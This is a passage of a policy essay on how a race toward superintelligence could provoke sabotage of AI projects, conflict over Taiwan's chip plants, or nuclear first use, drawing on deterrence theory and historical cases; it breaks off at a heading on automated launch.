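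METR's work at Anthropic suggests how hard this would be for a foreign intelligence service. Even with the company's cooperation and access to its internal data, METR could estimate the speed-up there only within a wide range. Spies might learn things that a company would hide from an evaluator, but they would be working from outside. Their government might then have to decide whether to go to war based on their estimate.

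Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. If governments misjudge each other's red lines, the first mild acts of sabotage can show where they are.

The comparison with the power grid is not very close. A national blackout would be unmistakable, and a rival has little reason to cause one in peacetime, whereas AI research is profitable every day and each advance looks much like the last. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* offers a better analogy. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure of going unpunished. A vague threat of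 sabotage might likewise make the leading state more careful without stopping its research.

The lagging state would also need time to act. MIRI takes seriously the possibility that a recursion could lead to superintelligence too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have the recursion taking months to years. With a year, a government could try milder measures and wait for the result, but with three weeks it would have to choose almost at once between doing nothing and launching its most destructive attack.

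Inspections would give more warning, but MIRI points out that the plan for getting them is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade the rival to accept inspectors, yet without inspectors the lagging state doesn't know which projects to threaten. It could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, although that would look like blackmail.

MIRI itself suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A foreign government could observe either more easily. But the earlier the line, the more ordinary the activity it forbids. A government that might risk war over an AI that was already redesigning itself would find it much harder to justify war over a new data centre.

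Mazarr doubts that there will be a single moment of danger. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand incremental steps, reaching some fields years before others, so no one advance would give its owner complete superiority. He adds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think in MAIM's terms so far, and that most reports on Chinese officials' views describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model. If Mazarr and these reports are right, a state that is behind would have less reason to attack and less opportunity. But Mazarr concedes that governments could act on mistaken fears.

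### What an attack could achieve

An attacker would have to damage enough of the programme to set it back. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney counters that computing power is currently very centralised, so an attacker might not need to hit hundreds. Both could be right, because a project may depend on a few sites while the country has many others it could move the work to.

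Destroying a data centre also doesn't destroy what its owners have learned. A trained model is a set of numbers that a company can copy to another building or country. Developers save versions during training, so if sabotage spoils the latest one, they can return to an earlier one and lose only the work done since. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a determined state could rebuild its data centres, put them underground or spread training over many sites.

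Cyberattacks have a similar weakness. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, is the best-known case of software destroying machinery, but MIRI notes that it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The computers used for AI vary in type and belong to different organisations, and operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power. MIRI therefore expects sabotage to slow a rival down but not stop it.

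An attack that halted American progress for six months would nearly close China's average lag of seven months if Chinese progress continued at the same speed. But Chinese progress might slow too, because a follower learns partly from the leader. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that Chinese leaders may be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, collect the results through espionage, and rely on China's ability to use the technology. Sabotaging the leader would be counterproductive for a state with that plan.

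Stealing a rival's model can also achieve much of what an attack would. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. One commenter on their essay counts this as a form of MAIM, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is less provocative than bombing, and the thief gains a model. But the victim would still have more computing power than the thief, so theft may not be enough if the winner is whoever can run the most copies.

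A state that wanted to delay its rival's AI programme for a long time would probably have to attack repeatedly. If each attack set the programme back by six months and carried a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, six attacks would delay it by three years, at a total risk of about 26 per cent. The rival would also learn from the earlier attacks, so the later ones might have to be larger.

The threat of sabotage may also fail to make a rival stop. Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman argued in 2025, in an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project an enemy destroys. If sabotage has a 70 per cent chance of working, a state that carries on still has a 30 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence, while one that stops has none. The threat gives a state a reason to stop only if carrying on would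 bring some harm beyond the loss of the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting the project would do some of that harm, because it would slow research even if no attack came. They also argue that a state which fortified its data centres and refused all talks would reveal its intentions, and that its rivals could then justifiably consider more serious measures. MIRI sees the danger in such measures. Once damaging the project is not enough, the lagging state has to threaten wider punishment, which raises the risk of a larger war.

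### Retaliation and attribution

The leading state could try to deter an attack by threatening to damage the lagging state's AI programme in return. But Mueller remarks that a state losing the race might gladly trade its rook for the opponent's queen. Suppose the leading state has 100 units of computing power, the lagging state has 40, and a project that could produce superintelligence needs 50. If each side destroyed half of the other's computing power, the leader would have 50 units left, just enough for the project. If each destroyed three-quarters, the leader would have 25 and the lagging state 10. The leader could then no longer complete the project, which the lagging state had too little computing power to complete even before the attacks.

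The leading state would therefore have to threaten something worse, but a worse threat may be harder to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Mueller is certain that some attacks would be too small, subtle or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response. Nobody can be sure where that threshold lies, and he thinks even the government that would have to decide may not know.

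A missile attack on American data centres would leave no doubt about who launched it, because very few states could. It might also unintentionally make the United States fear a nuclear attack. Delaney observes that China's existing long-range missiles do not seem to allow strikes that the United States would know were non-nuclear. American officers might have less than half an hour to decide what the approaching missiles carried. Delaney therefore thinks China is much less likely to fire missiles than to use cyberattacks or deniable sabotage.

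These quieter attacks may be hard to attribute to whoever carried them out, and the threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attribution harder by imitating another country's code and methods. Mueller adds that an attack which is easy to hide will usually have limited effects. It may still be worth trying, because a cyberattack can be cheap enough that even a small chance of success would justify the expense.

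Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the prospect of sabotage discourages a risky project whoever the saboteur might be. But this is hard to reconcile with their claim that early attacks can show a rival where the limits are. A company whose training run fails for no clear reason cannot know that a foreign government wants it to stop, or what would satisfy that government. The lagging state can hide its part in the sabotage and hope for a delay, or reveal it and bargain, which also invites retaliation.

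Blaming the wrong state for an attack could be more dangerous than not knowing whom to blame. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in that position might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. If Russia damaged a data centre during a crisis over Taiwan, American leaders would probably suspect China first. They might then retaliate against China, which would see an unprovoked attack.

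Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would set American AI back by at least six months and, if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work roughly as its proponents predict.

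The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks with that effect and the United States does not back down. Delaney does not draw this conclusion, and the number shouldn't carry much weight, because it multiplies three guesses and assumes that the United States tries to get there alone. But it does show that anyone who finds MAIM plausible also has to take seriously the possibility that it ends in war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI infrastructure better able to survive an attack, which would reduce the temptation to attack it.

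### Attacks on nuclear programmes

No government has fought a war to stop a rival's AI, but several have attacked nuclear programmes for similar reasons. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) collects cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Governments considered attacks far more often than they made them. They were more likely to do either when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies conflicted sharply, or when the country building the facilities was highly autocratic. How threatening a government finds its rival therefore matters as well as what the rival is building.

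Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor in 1981 is the most famous success. The reactor never operated, and Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. But most of Iraq's scientists survived. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined programme to enrich uranium. That programme ended only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Israel had more lasting success in Syria, which never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

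Iran's nuclear programme was larger and better protected. Israel began a major attack on it on 13 June 2025. On 22 June American aircraft bombed the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz, and cruise missiles from an American submarine hit a nuclear complex at Isfahan. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Inspectors could no longer account for the uranium Iran had enriched close to weapons grade. The American and Israeli campaign continued into 2026, and Perry World House judges that it has neither destroyed Iran's nuclear facilities nor forced Iran to give up its programme in negotiations.

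AI programmes resemble Iran's nuclear programme more than Syria's, because they have many sites, large staffs and knowledge that survives the loss of a building. They are also harder to set back in one respect, because anyone with a model's file can copy it, which is impossible with enriched uranium. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to the uranium, since they are scarce and take a long time to replace.

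The targets in these cases could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before its first nuclear test, and decided against it. In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese border, Soviet officials sounded out American officials about an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had a small nuclear arsenal by then, and no attack followed. Iraq did fire missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but it was already losing a war and had no realistic hope of ending Israel's nuclear programme.

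Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint. Even the threat of conventional retaliation can deter an attack, as in 1994, when the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but knew that North Korean artillery could shell Seoul in response. Another explanation is that governments have less to gain from a preventive attack once a rival has the bomb, because it is too late to stop the rival from getting it.

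The leading state already has nuclear weapons, but it does not yet have the AI that its rival fears. The lagging state could still attack to stop it from getting that AI, so the absence of past attacks on nuclear-armed states' programmes is weaker evidence of future restraint than it looks.

Nuclear weapons don't deter every conventional attack. Perry World House mentions the fighting of May 2025, when India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. A month later Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones to destroy several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon. India and Pakistan stopped fighting within days, though, and Ukraine was already fighting for its survival. Neither attack threatened something the victim believed its future power depended on.

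### Taiwan and its chip plants

A lagging state might think that an attack on its rival's AI would fail or be too dangerous, but still expect AI to change the military balance. It would then have a reason to fight over its most important disputes before that happens. China's most important dispute is over Taiwan, which its government has sought to control since 1949. If China's leaders came to believe that American AI would soon make an invasion hopeless, they would have to choose between attempting one now and giving up the option of using force.

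Taiwan also matters directly to the AI race because, as Rendall and colleagues note, it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, including those the American company Nvidia designs for AI. American export controls limit which of these chips Chinese companies may buy, so the United States relies on TSMC's plants for its AI more than China does.

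China would have great trouble running the plants even if it captured them intact. Their most important machines come from the Dutch company ASML and need its engineers and spare parts. The plants also need imported chemicals, American design software and thousands of skilled workers, many of whom might leave or refuse to cooperate. Fighting or power cuts could ruin delicate equipment, and the Taiwanese or the Americans might disable the plants on purpose. A quick victory would still probably leave China with factories it could not fully use for years.

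China might gain more by denying Taiwan's chips to others. Suppose the United States starts with 100 units of AI computing power and adds 100 a year, 80 of them from Taiwan. China starts with 20 and adds 20 a year from its own plants.

| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 |
| After three years of peace | 400 | 80 | 5 to 1 |
| After three years without Taiwan's chips | 160 | 80 | 2 to 1 |

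In this invented example, China would cut the American advantage by more than half without making any more chips. It would again accept a loss to inflict a larger one on the United States, and it might do so with a blockade that left the chip plants standing.

The example also shows why chips are a poor reason for war if superintelligence is close. The United States would keep the 100 units it had, because chips keep working after the factory that made them closes. Six months into the war it would have 110 units to China's 30. If the decisive breakthrough needed only the computing power already installed, losing Taiwan would not prevent it. The war might well persuade the American government to speed up AI development and take fewer precautions.

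The figures also assume that China's own chip production would survive. Sanctions would cut off the foreign equipment it depends on, and in a war the United States might attack the plants. Chinese manufacturers also buy large numbers of Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and machinery. An American naval blockade could stop much of China's trade and oil imports. A failed invasion would be worse still for China's leaders, who have tied their reputation to unification and might not stay in power after such a humiliation.

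Changes in where chips are made could hasten or delay a war over Taiwan. TSMC has been building plants in Arizona, and the more they produce, the less a war would hurt American AI. Chinese leaders who wanted to slow American AI this way would have to act soon. But if American leaders needed Taiwan less, they might also become less willing to defend it, which would give China a reason to wait. China would have another reason to wait if its leaders expected their efforts to make better chips at home to succeed.

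A war over Taiwan would probably become entangled with the AI race. Mueller expects that either side might threaten or attack the other's AI sector in such a war, to weaken its economy and armed forces or to force concessions. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. A Chinese government that would never have bombed a data centre in peacetime might then see an opportunity to set back American AI at little extra risk. But leaders trying to keep the war limited would have good reason not to attack each other's homelands.

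Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. This seems more plausible than an attack on the AI programme alone, because China's leaders would not have to believe that superintelligence was near. A modest fear that waiting would weaken their position might be enough, when combined with a dispute they have long said they might fight over.

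### Japan in 1941

Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state driven by strategic desperation into a disastrous war, and thinks it plausible that Chinese leaders would feel a similar desperation if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

Japan had been fighting in China for four years when it moved troops into southern Indochina in July 1941. The United States responded by freezing Japan's assets, which in practice cut off its oil. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last less than two years in a war. The United States had also begun a very large naval building programme. The Japanese navy was about 70 per cent as strong as the American navy at the end of 1941, and its planners expected that figure to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944.

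Japan's leaders could give in to American demands, wait, or fight. Giving in meant leaving China and losing gains that had taken years of war and many thousands of lives. If they waited, their fuel would run down while the American fleet grew. They chose to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and to attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor so that it could not interfere. They hoped that Americans would decide a long war in the Pacific was not worth fighting and agree to terms, and they had no plan to conquer the United States.

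Several of Japan's leaders knew the odds were poor. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned that he could do well for the first six months or a year but had no confidence in what came after. Besides any overconfidence, Japan's leaders had persuaded themselves that peace on American terms would also ruin the country, only more slowly, so even a bad gamble seemed acceptable. By August 1945 American bombing had destroyed large parts of most of Japan's major cities, and Japan lost its empire when it surrendered that month.

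A state lagging in AI would have more reason to wait than Japan did. Chips can keep working for years, whereas ships use up oil as they run. China also makes its own chips, its best models are only months behind, and its nuclear arsenal is growing. Leaders of a lagging state today would also have to fear losing their cities on the first day of the war, which Japan's leaders, like Germany's in 1914, did not.

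The two cases are more alike in how a war might begin. Japan attacked the American fleet because it wanted territory elsewhere and expected the United States to defend it. Chinese leaders who decided to invade Taiwan would similarly have to choose whether to strike American bases and ships in the western Pacific first. If they did, their war over Taiwan would begin as a war with the United States.

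American officials meant their economic pressure to restrain Japan, but it also gave the Japanese navy something close to a deadline, because every month of delay used up fuel it would need for fighting. Export controls on chips have not given China such a deadline so far. A forecast of when American superintelligence would arrive could come closer to doing so if it were widely believed.

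## Nuclear first use: three routes to the decision

A lagging state's leaders might use nuclear weapons first because they expect a rival to launch a disarming strike, are losing a conventional war, or want to destroy the rival's AI project. Leaders who fear a disarming strike have to judge what the rival is about to do. In the other two cases, they have to judge how the rival would react to a few nuclear explosions. Leaders who attack an AI project also have to judge whether it would recover.

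### Striking before the weapons are lost

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear alone could make two rational opponents fight when both preferred peace. In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

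The decision comes down to a simple rule. Let *S* be what a war costs a state that strikes first, *H* the higher cost if its rival strikes first, and *p* the chance that the rival will attack. If the state waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing, so waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Striking costs *S* whatever the rival was planning. The state does better to strike when

*p* > *S* / *H*.

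This is a special case of a rule from Schelling, which compares how bad it would be to attack a rival that meant no harm with how bad it would be to wait if the rival did mean harm.

If both sides have survivable forces, striking first might bring a loss of 95 and being struck first a loss of 100, because either war would ruin the country. The leader should then wait unless the chance of an attack is above 95 per cent. If the rival could destroy the state's arsenal, the loss from being struck first might be 200, because the state would lose its weapons and probably its existence. If the loss from striking first were 80, the threshold for striking would fall to 40 per cent.

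The figure of 80 is a low estimate of the loss from striking first, because a lagging state would be very unlikely to disarm the leading state, which would retaliate with most of its weapons. If the loss were 190, the threshold would be back at 95 per cent. Using its weapons would bring on much of the damage that a threatened state fears, which weakens the common argument that it must "use or lose" them. The leading state has more to gain from going first, since AI might help it destroy the other side's forces. The lagging state's leaders would know this, and might fear an attack mainly because they thought their rival's threshold had fallen.

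Schelling found that these fears do not keep reinforcing each other until one side attacks, provided both sides calculate carefully and can see the same facts. In one of his examples, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is below 50 per cent for both sides, neither chooses to attack. Each can see that the other has no reason to attack in self-defence, so fear of the other's fear gives neither a further reason to attack. If the chance is above 50 per cent for even one side, both choose to attack.

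Imperfect warning systems can create a spiral of mutual fear. A radar crew may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or the reverse, and a rule that makes one error rarer usually makes the other more common. A frightened government will accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and may also start accepting weaker evidence.

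Suppose each side has a 2 per cent chance of attacking for its own reasons, plus 50 per cent of the chance it sees of the other attacking. Both chances settle at 4 per cent. If each side adds 90 per cent of the other's chance instead, both settle at 20 per cent. If each adds 95 per cent, both reach 40 per cent, which is high enough to make the state with the vulnerable arsenal strike deliberately. So when both governments are already very nervous, a small increase in nervousness can greatly raise the chance of an attack.

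### Why almost every leader has waited

No government has ever used nuclear weapons to forestall an attack, and pre-emption is rare even with conventional weapons. *Striking First* (Betts, 2003) cites a study in which the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Israeli attack of 1967. Betts argues that pre-emption is rare because a government can rarely tell whether a rival is mobilising to attack or is frightened too. Starting a war is certain to do harm, even though the enemy might never have attacked.

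Leaders who wait can also change their minds, at least while their forces survive. For the state with a threshold of 40 per cent, waiting another day is worthwhile if the crisis is more than 1.5 times as likely to end peacefully that day as to end in an attack. For a state with survivable forces, waiting is worthwhile even if an attack is up to 19 times as likely as a peaceful end. President Kennedy feared war during the Cuban missile crisis, but that included wars he might start himself, and he presumably thought a Soviet surprise attack was much less likely than war in general.

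Waiting has also given threats time to disappear. In the early 1950s, several prominent Americans, including Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it grew stronger. They saw Stalin much as people later saw the Hitler of 1936, but he died within a few years. Others considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, but by the early 1970s President Nixon had made China a tacit partner against Moscow. Betts takes these cases as evidence for patience. They are also a reason to be wary of forecasts, because the people who wanted war had been confident that the danger would only grow.

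Moral feeling may also have mattered. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Historical Trends on Preemption* says that the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly probably mainly because Americans were strongly averse to starting wars. The effect of this aversion is hard to separate from the practical reasons, since the United States had few bombs at first and could not be sure that they would win a war. It is also unclear how much the aversion would restrain a government that believed its country was about to lose its independence.

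### Using a few weapons to stop a losing war

Limited nuclear use means firing a few weapons, usually at military targets, while holding the rest back. The explosions might destroy part of an advancing army and force the remainder to spread out. They would also show the enemy that the war had become far more dangerous. Sparing the enemy's cities would leave it a reason to stop. This is a much more extreme form of brinkmanship, because neither government would know whether it could control what came next.

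During the Cold War, NATO thought it might lose a conventional war in Europe, where the Soviet Union and its allies had more troops and tanks. Its strategy from 1967, called flexible response, was to resist with conventional forces at first, use nuclear weapons on a limited scale if those forces were failing, and keep an all-out nuclear attack as the last resort. The American stockpile in Europe peaked at about 7,000 nuclear weapons, including artillery shells and land mines. The allies never fully agreed on when to use the first one. West Germans had particular reason to worry, because many of the weapons would have exploded on German soil. In a 1955 air exercise called Carte Blanche, NATO simulated 335 nuclear explosions, which would have killed an estimated 1.7 million Germans.

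States have often planned for nuclear first use when their conventional forces were weak. In 1982 the Soviet Union, which had the larger army, pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, when its army was in decline.

#### Russia's doctrine and the test of 2022

Russia's 2014 military doctrine allowed it to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack only if the attack endangered the state's existence. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) requires only that the attack create a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, an analysis from the Polish research institute PISM, describes the change as an attempt to intimidate NATO that also reflects the weakening of Russia's conventional forces.

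Many American officials have long suspected that Russia's real threshold for using nuclear weapons is lower than its published one, and that it might use one early to make an enemy give up. This supposed strategy is known as "escalate to de-escalate". The war in Ukraine offered a partial test. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, describes how Russian forces were retreating in the autumn of 2022 when Russia announced that it was annexing the Ukrainian regions it held and promised to defend them by all available means. Russia seems to have been trying to make the loss of these regions look like a threat to the Russian state. Few governments accepted the annexation, the leaders of China and India spoke publicly against any use of nuclear weapons, and Russia did not use one.

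Russia has suffered serious setbacks in its conventional war against Ukraine, including the occupation of part of its own Kursk region by Ukrainian troops in August 2024, without using a nuclear weapon. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, concludes that nuclear weapons are "essentially unusable", but the evidence does not support a claim that strong. Nobody outside the Russian government knows whether it seriously considered using them, and its army avoided the complete collapse that would have tested its leaders most severely.

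Podvig argues that Russia could not credibly claim that it faced destruction in Ukraine, because it could avoid defeat by stopping the war and withdrawing. Other governments would probably make the same argument if China threatened to use nuclear weapons to save a failing invasion of Taiwan. China's leaders might find it less persuasive, because they regard Taiwan as theirs.

#### Pakistan's four thresholds

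Pakistan has a smaller army and economy than India and has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. In the early 2000s Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of its nuclear planning, gave four circumstances in which it might use them:

- India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory
- India destroys a large part of its army or air force
- India strangles its economy
- India pushes it into political collapse or large-scale internal subversion

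In 2011 Pakistan first tested Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, which it says is meant to stop an invading Indian force. Since 2003 India's doctrine has been to answer any nuclear attack on its territory or forces with massive retaliation. If India means this, Pakistan could not expect a nuclear exchange to stay small, even if it used its weapons only against Indian troops on Pakistani soil. Pakistan may doubt that India would destroy Pakistani cities over the loss of some tanks, but India may hope that Pakistan is not sure enough of this to take the risk.

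#### Does this apply to inferiority in AI?

NATO, Russia and Pakistan all prepared to use nuclear weapons if an enemy was winning a war against them. A lagging state would be in the same position if its rival's AI-equipped forces were defeating its army and advancing into its territory, and its nuclear threats would then be about as believable. They would be less believable if the state had only fallen behind, because it would have no advancing army to stop.

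Kidwai's last two circumstances most closely resemble the effects of an AI lead in peacetime. Without sending soldiers, a rival might strangle an economy by shutting down its banks and power stations, or undermine a government with propaganda. Pakistan's leaders left these thresholds vague, probably on purpose. A government that was gradually losing control would also find it hard to decide when nuclear use had become reasonable.

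Another of Russia's conditions for nuclear use could apply to AI. It allows nuclear use after an enemy action that affects critical state or military infrastructure, if the damage would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. The action does not have to be physical, so a cyberattack on nuclear command networks could qualify. The Russian government also lists missile defences, unmanned combat vehicles and strike systems in space among the military risks it wants to deter, though it does not mention AI. But meeting a condition does not oblige Russia to use nuclear weapons. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 arguably met the infrastructure condition, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

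Limited use might also work less well against an enemy with better AI. NATO expected to aim at columns of tanks, but an army that relied on thousands of dispersed drones would offer fewer targets worth a nuclear weapon. Short-range missiles such as Nasr have to be fairly near the front, where the enemy could find and destroy them quickly, so commanders might want to fire them early.

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could disable electronics over a wide area without directly killing anyone on the ground. In 1962 an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites. A lagging state might see such an explosion as a way to blind its rival's AI. But the explosion would probably damage many of the state's own satellites too, and the rival might think a larger attack was about to follow.

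### Striking an AI project

A lagging state could use nuclear weapons on a rival's data centres and chip plants before the rival had superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers this possibility in arguing against an American race to build superintelligence. Supporters of such a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that rational governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their existence.

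Katzke and Futerman recognise that a full nuclear war would be about as bad for America's rivals as American superintelligence. But a rival might believe it could contain a small attack, whether with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, which usually have shorter ranges and are meant for the battlefield. The United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war, so it might not retaliate with nuclear weapons. They argue that a rival might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity if the attack could remove the American lead.

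Suppose a lagging state rates the harm from a rival's superintelligence at 100 and the harm from a nuclear war at 200, and a limited strike has an even chance of stopping the project if it does not escalate. The strike is worthwhile if the chance of escalation is below one in three. That limit falls to one in six if the strike has only a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project, or to one in nine if the chance is even but the state rates the harm from the rival's superintelligence at only 40. A leader could therefore choose such a strike without preferring nuclear war to defeat, but would have to be fairly confident that it would work and stay limited.

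It is hard to see how a strike could do both. Mazarr argues that conventional weapons could not hit hundreds of AI targets. A lagging state might therefore consider nuclear ones, but the victim would not see an attack with hundreds of nuclear weapons as limited. An attack on two or three sites might be small enough, but it would leave copies of the models and many other data centres intact.

The word "tactical" is also misleading here. Most American data centres are thousands of kilometres from China and Russia, so the weapons would probably have to arrive on long-range missiles, submarine-launched missiles or bombers. American officers could not tell from a missile's flight whether its warhead was small, or be sure that no more missiles were coming. The world's largest cluster of data centres is in northern Virginia, close to Washington, and missiles flying towards it would look like an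 attack on the government.

Even if American leaders understood that the attack was limited, they would have strong reasons to retaliate. Doing nothing would show every nuclear-armed state that it could bomb the United States and survive. The attack would also have to come before the United States had superintelligence, when American nuclear forces were intact and the attacker was no better protected than it is today. American leaders might destroy the attacker's data centres with a similar number of nuclear weapons, which would leave the attacker behind in AI and at war.

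A nuclear weapon would also add little against most AI targets. Conventional missiles or sabotage can wreck a data centre, and Katzke and Futerman note that a non-nuclear attack would seem less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation. The exception is a data centre deep underground. If the leading state moved its most important project into a mountain, the project would be protected from conventional attack, but a nuclear weapon might then be the rival's only way to destroy it.

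Katzke and Futerman think that a rival would also hold back if it expected to win the race itself. China's leaders still have some reason to expect this. A nuclear strike on an AI project would make sense only to a government that had lost hope of winning, expected something close to national destruction, and was convinced that a few explosions would solve the problem. Few leaders would believe all three at once.

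### Conventional attacks that reach nuclear forces

A war that began without any plan for nuclear use could give a state reason to fear losing its nuclear weapons. *Would China Go Nuclear?* (Talmadge 2017) examines how this might happen in a conventional war between the United States and China. American forces would want to attack missiles, submarines, air defences and command networks that threatened them. Some of these would also protect, control or form part of China's nuclear arsenal. In the confusion of war, Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them. Limited nuclear use might then seem their "least-bad" choice.

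China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American commander who destroyed a DF-26 launcher to protect an aircraft carrier might also destroy part of China's nuclear deterrent. At sea, the sensors and aircraft used to hunt China's attack submarines could also find its nuclear missile submarines. In an essay republished in Al Majalla as *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, Talmadge argues that if the United States fought as it has for the past 30 years, damage to China's nuclear forces would be "all but guaranteed".

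Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who commanded American forces in the Pacific, disagrees. In 2015 he put the odds of a nuclear exchange between the two countries at "somewhere between nil and zero". In Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he objects that Talmadge assumes the United States would open any conflict with a full-scale air and missile assault, and that she does not discuss how high the nuclear threshold is. American leaders could choose to fight a more limited war, but that would mean not attacking some of the missiles that were sinking their ships, and they might not be willing to hold back after the first heavy losses.

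An AI lead would probably make Talmadge's scenario more dangerous. Software that finds mobile launchers faster will find nuclear launchers along with conventional ones, and Chinese leaders would know this. In a passage reproduced by the blog American Power (2018), Talmadge takes comfort that neither government seemed to fear a nuclear attack out of the blue. A Chinese government that believed American AI could locate its submarines might no longer share that confidence. It would then see the loss of a few launchers as the start of a disarming strike, whereas in 2018 it might have put the loss down to bad luck.

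### Launch on warning

A state that fears a disarming strike can plan to launch its missiles on warning. This makes even vulnerable silos useful for deterrence, because the attacker can expect to find them empty. Russia's doctrine allows a nuclear response if there is reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against it, or if large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones cross its border. American defence officials have said for several years that China is also working towards launch on warning.

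If leaders launch on a false warning, their state becomes the first to use nuclear weapons while they believe they are retaliating. How far they should trust an alarm depends heavily on how likely they thought an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred. On an ordinary day, when the leaders put the chance of an attack at one in a thousand, an alarm has only about a 9 per cent chance of being real. In a crisis, when they put it at one in ten, the chance that the alarm is real rises to 92 per cent. That is below the 95 per cent threshold for a state with survivable forces, but far above the 40 per cent threshold for a state with vulnerable ones. Fear and vulnerable weapons therefore make false alarms more dangerous, even if the equipment is no worse.

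Leaders may also lack the time for these calculations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) estimates that they have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and decide what to do. Hypersonic weapons that use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences could reduce this to less than ten minutes. People under that much pressure tend to fix on the first idea anyone suggests. During the Cuban missile crisis, several of the most dangerous American proposals came in the first days, but Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them.

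Better AI could also help a lagging state recognise a false alarm, for instance by comparing radar and satellite data faster than its officers. But its leaders might distrust a reassuring result as much as an alarming one, because a rival with more capable AI could have interfered with the data.

Schelling's 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* recommends forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash. A state whose weapons can survive an attack can wait for proof that it is being attacked. A lagging state would consider launch on warning because it doubted that its weapons would survive.

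### Delegated and automated launch

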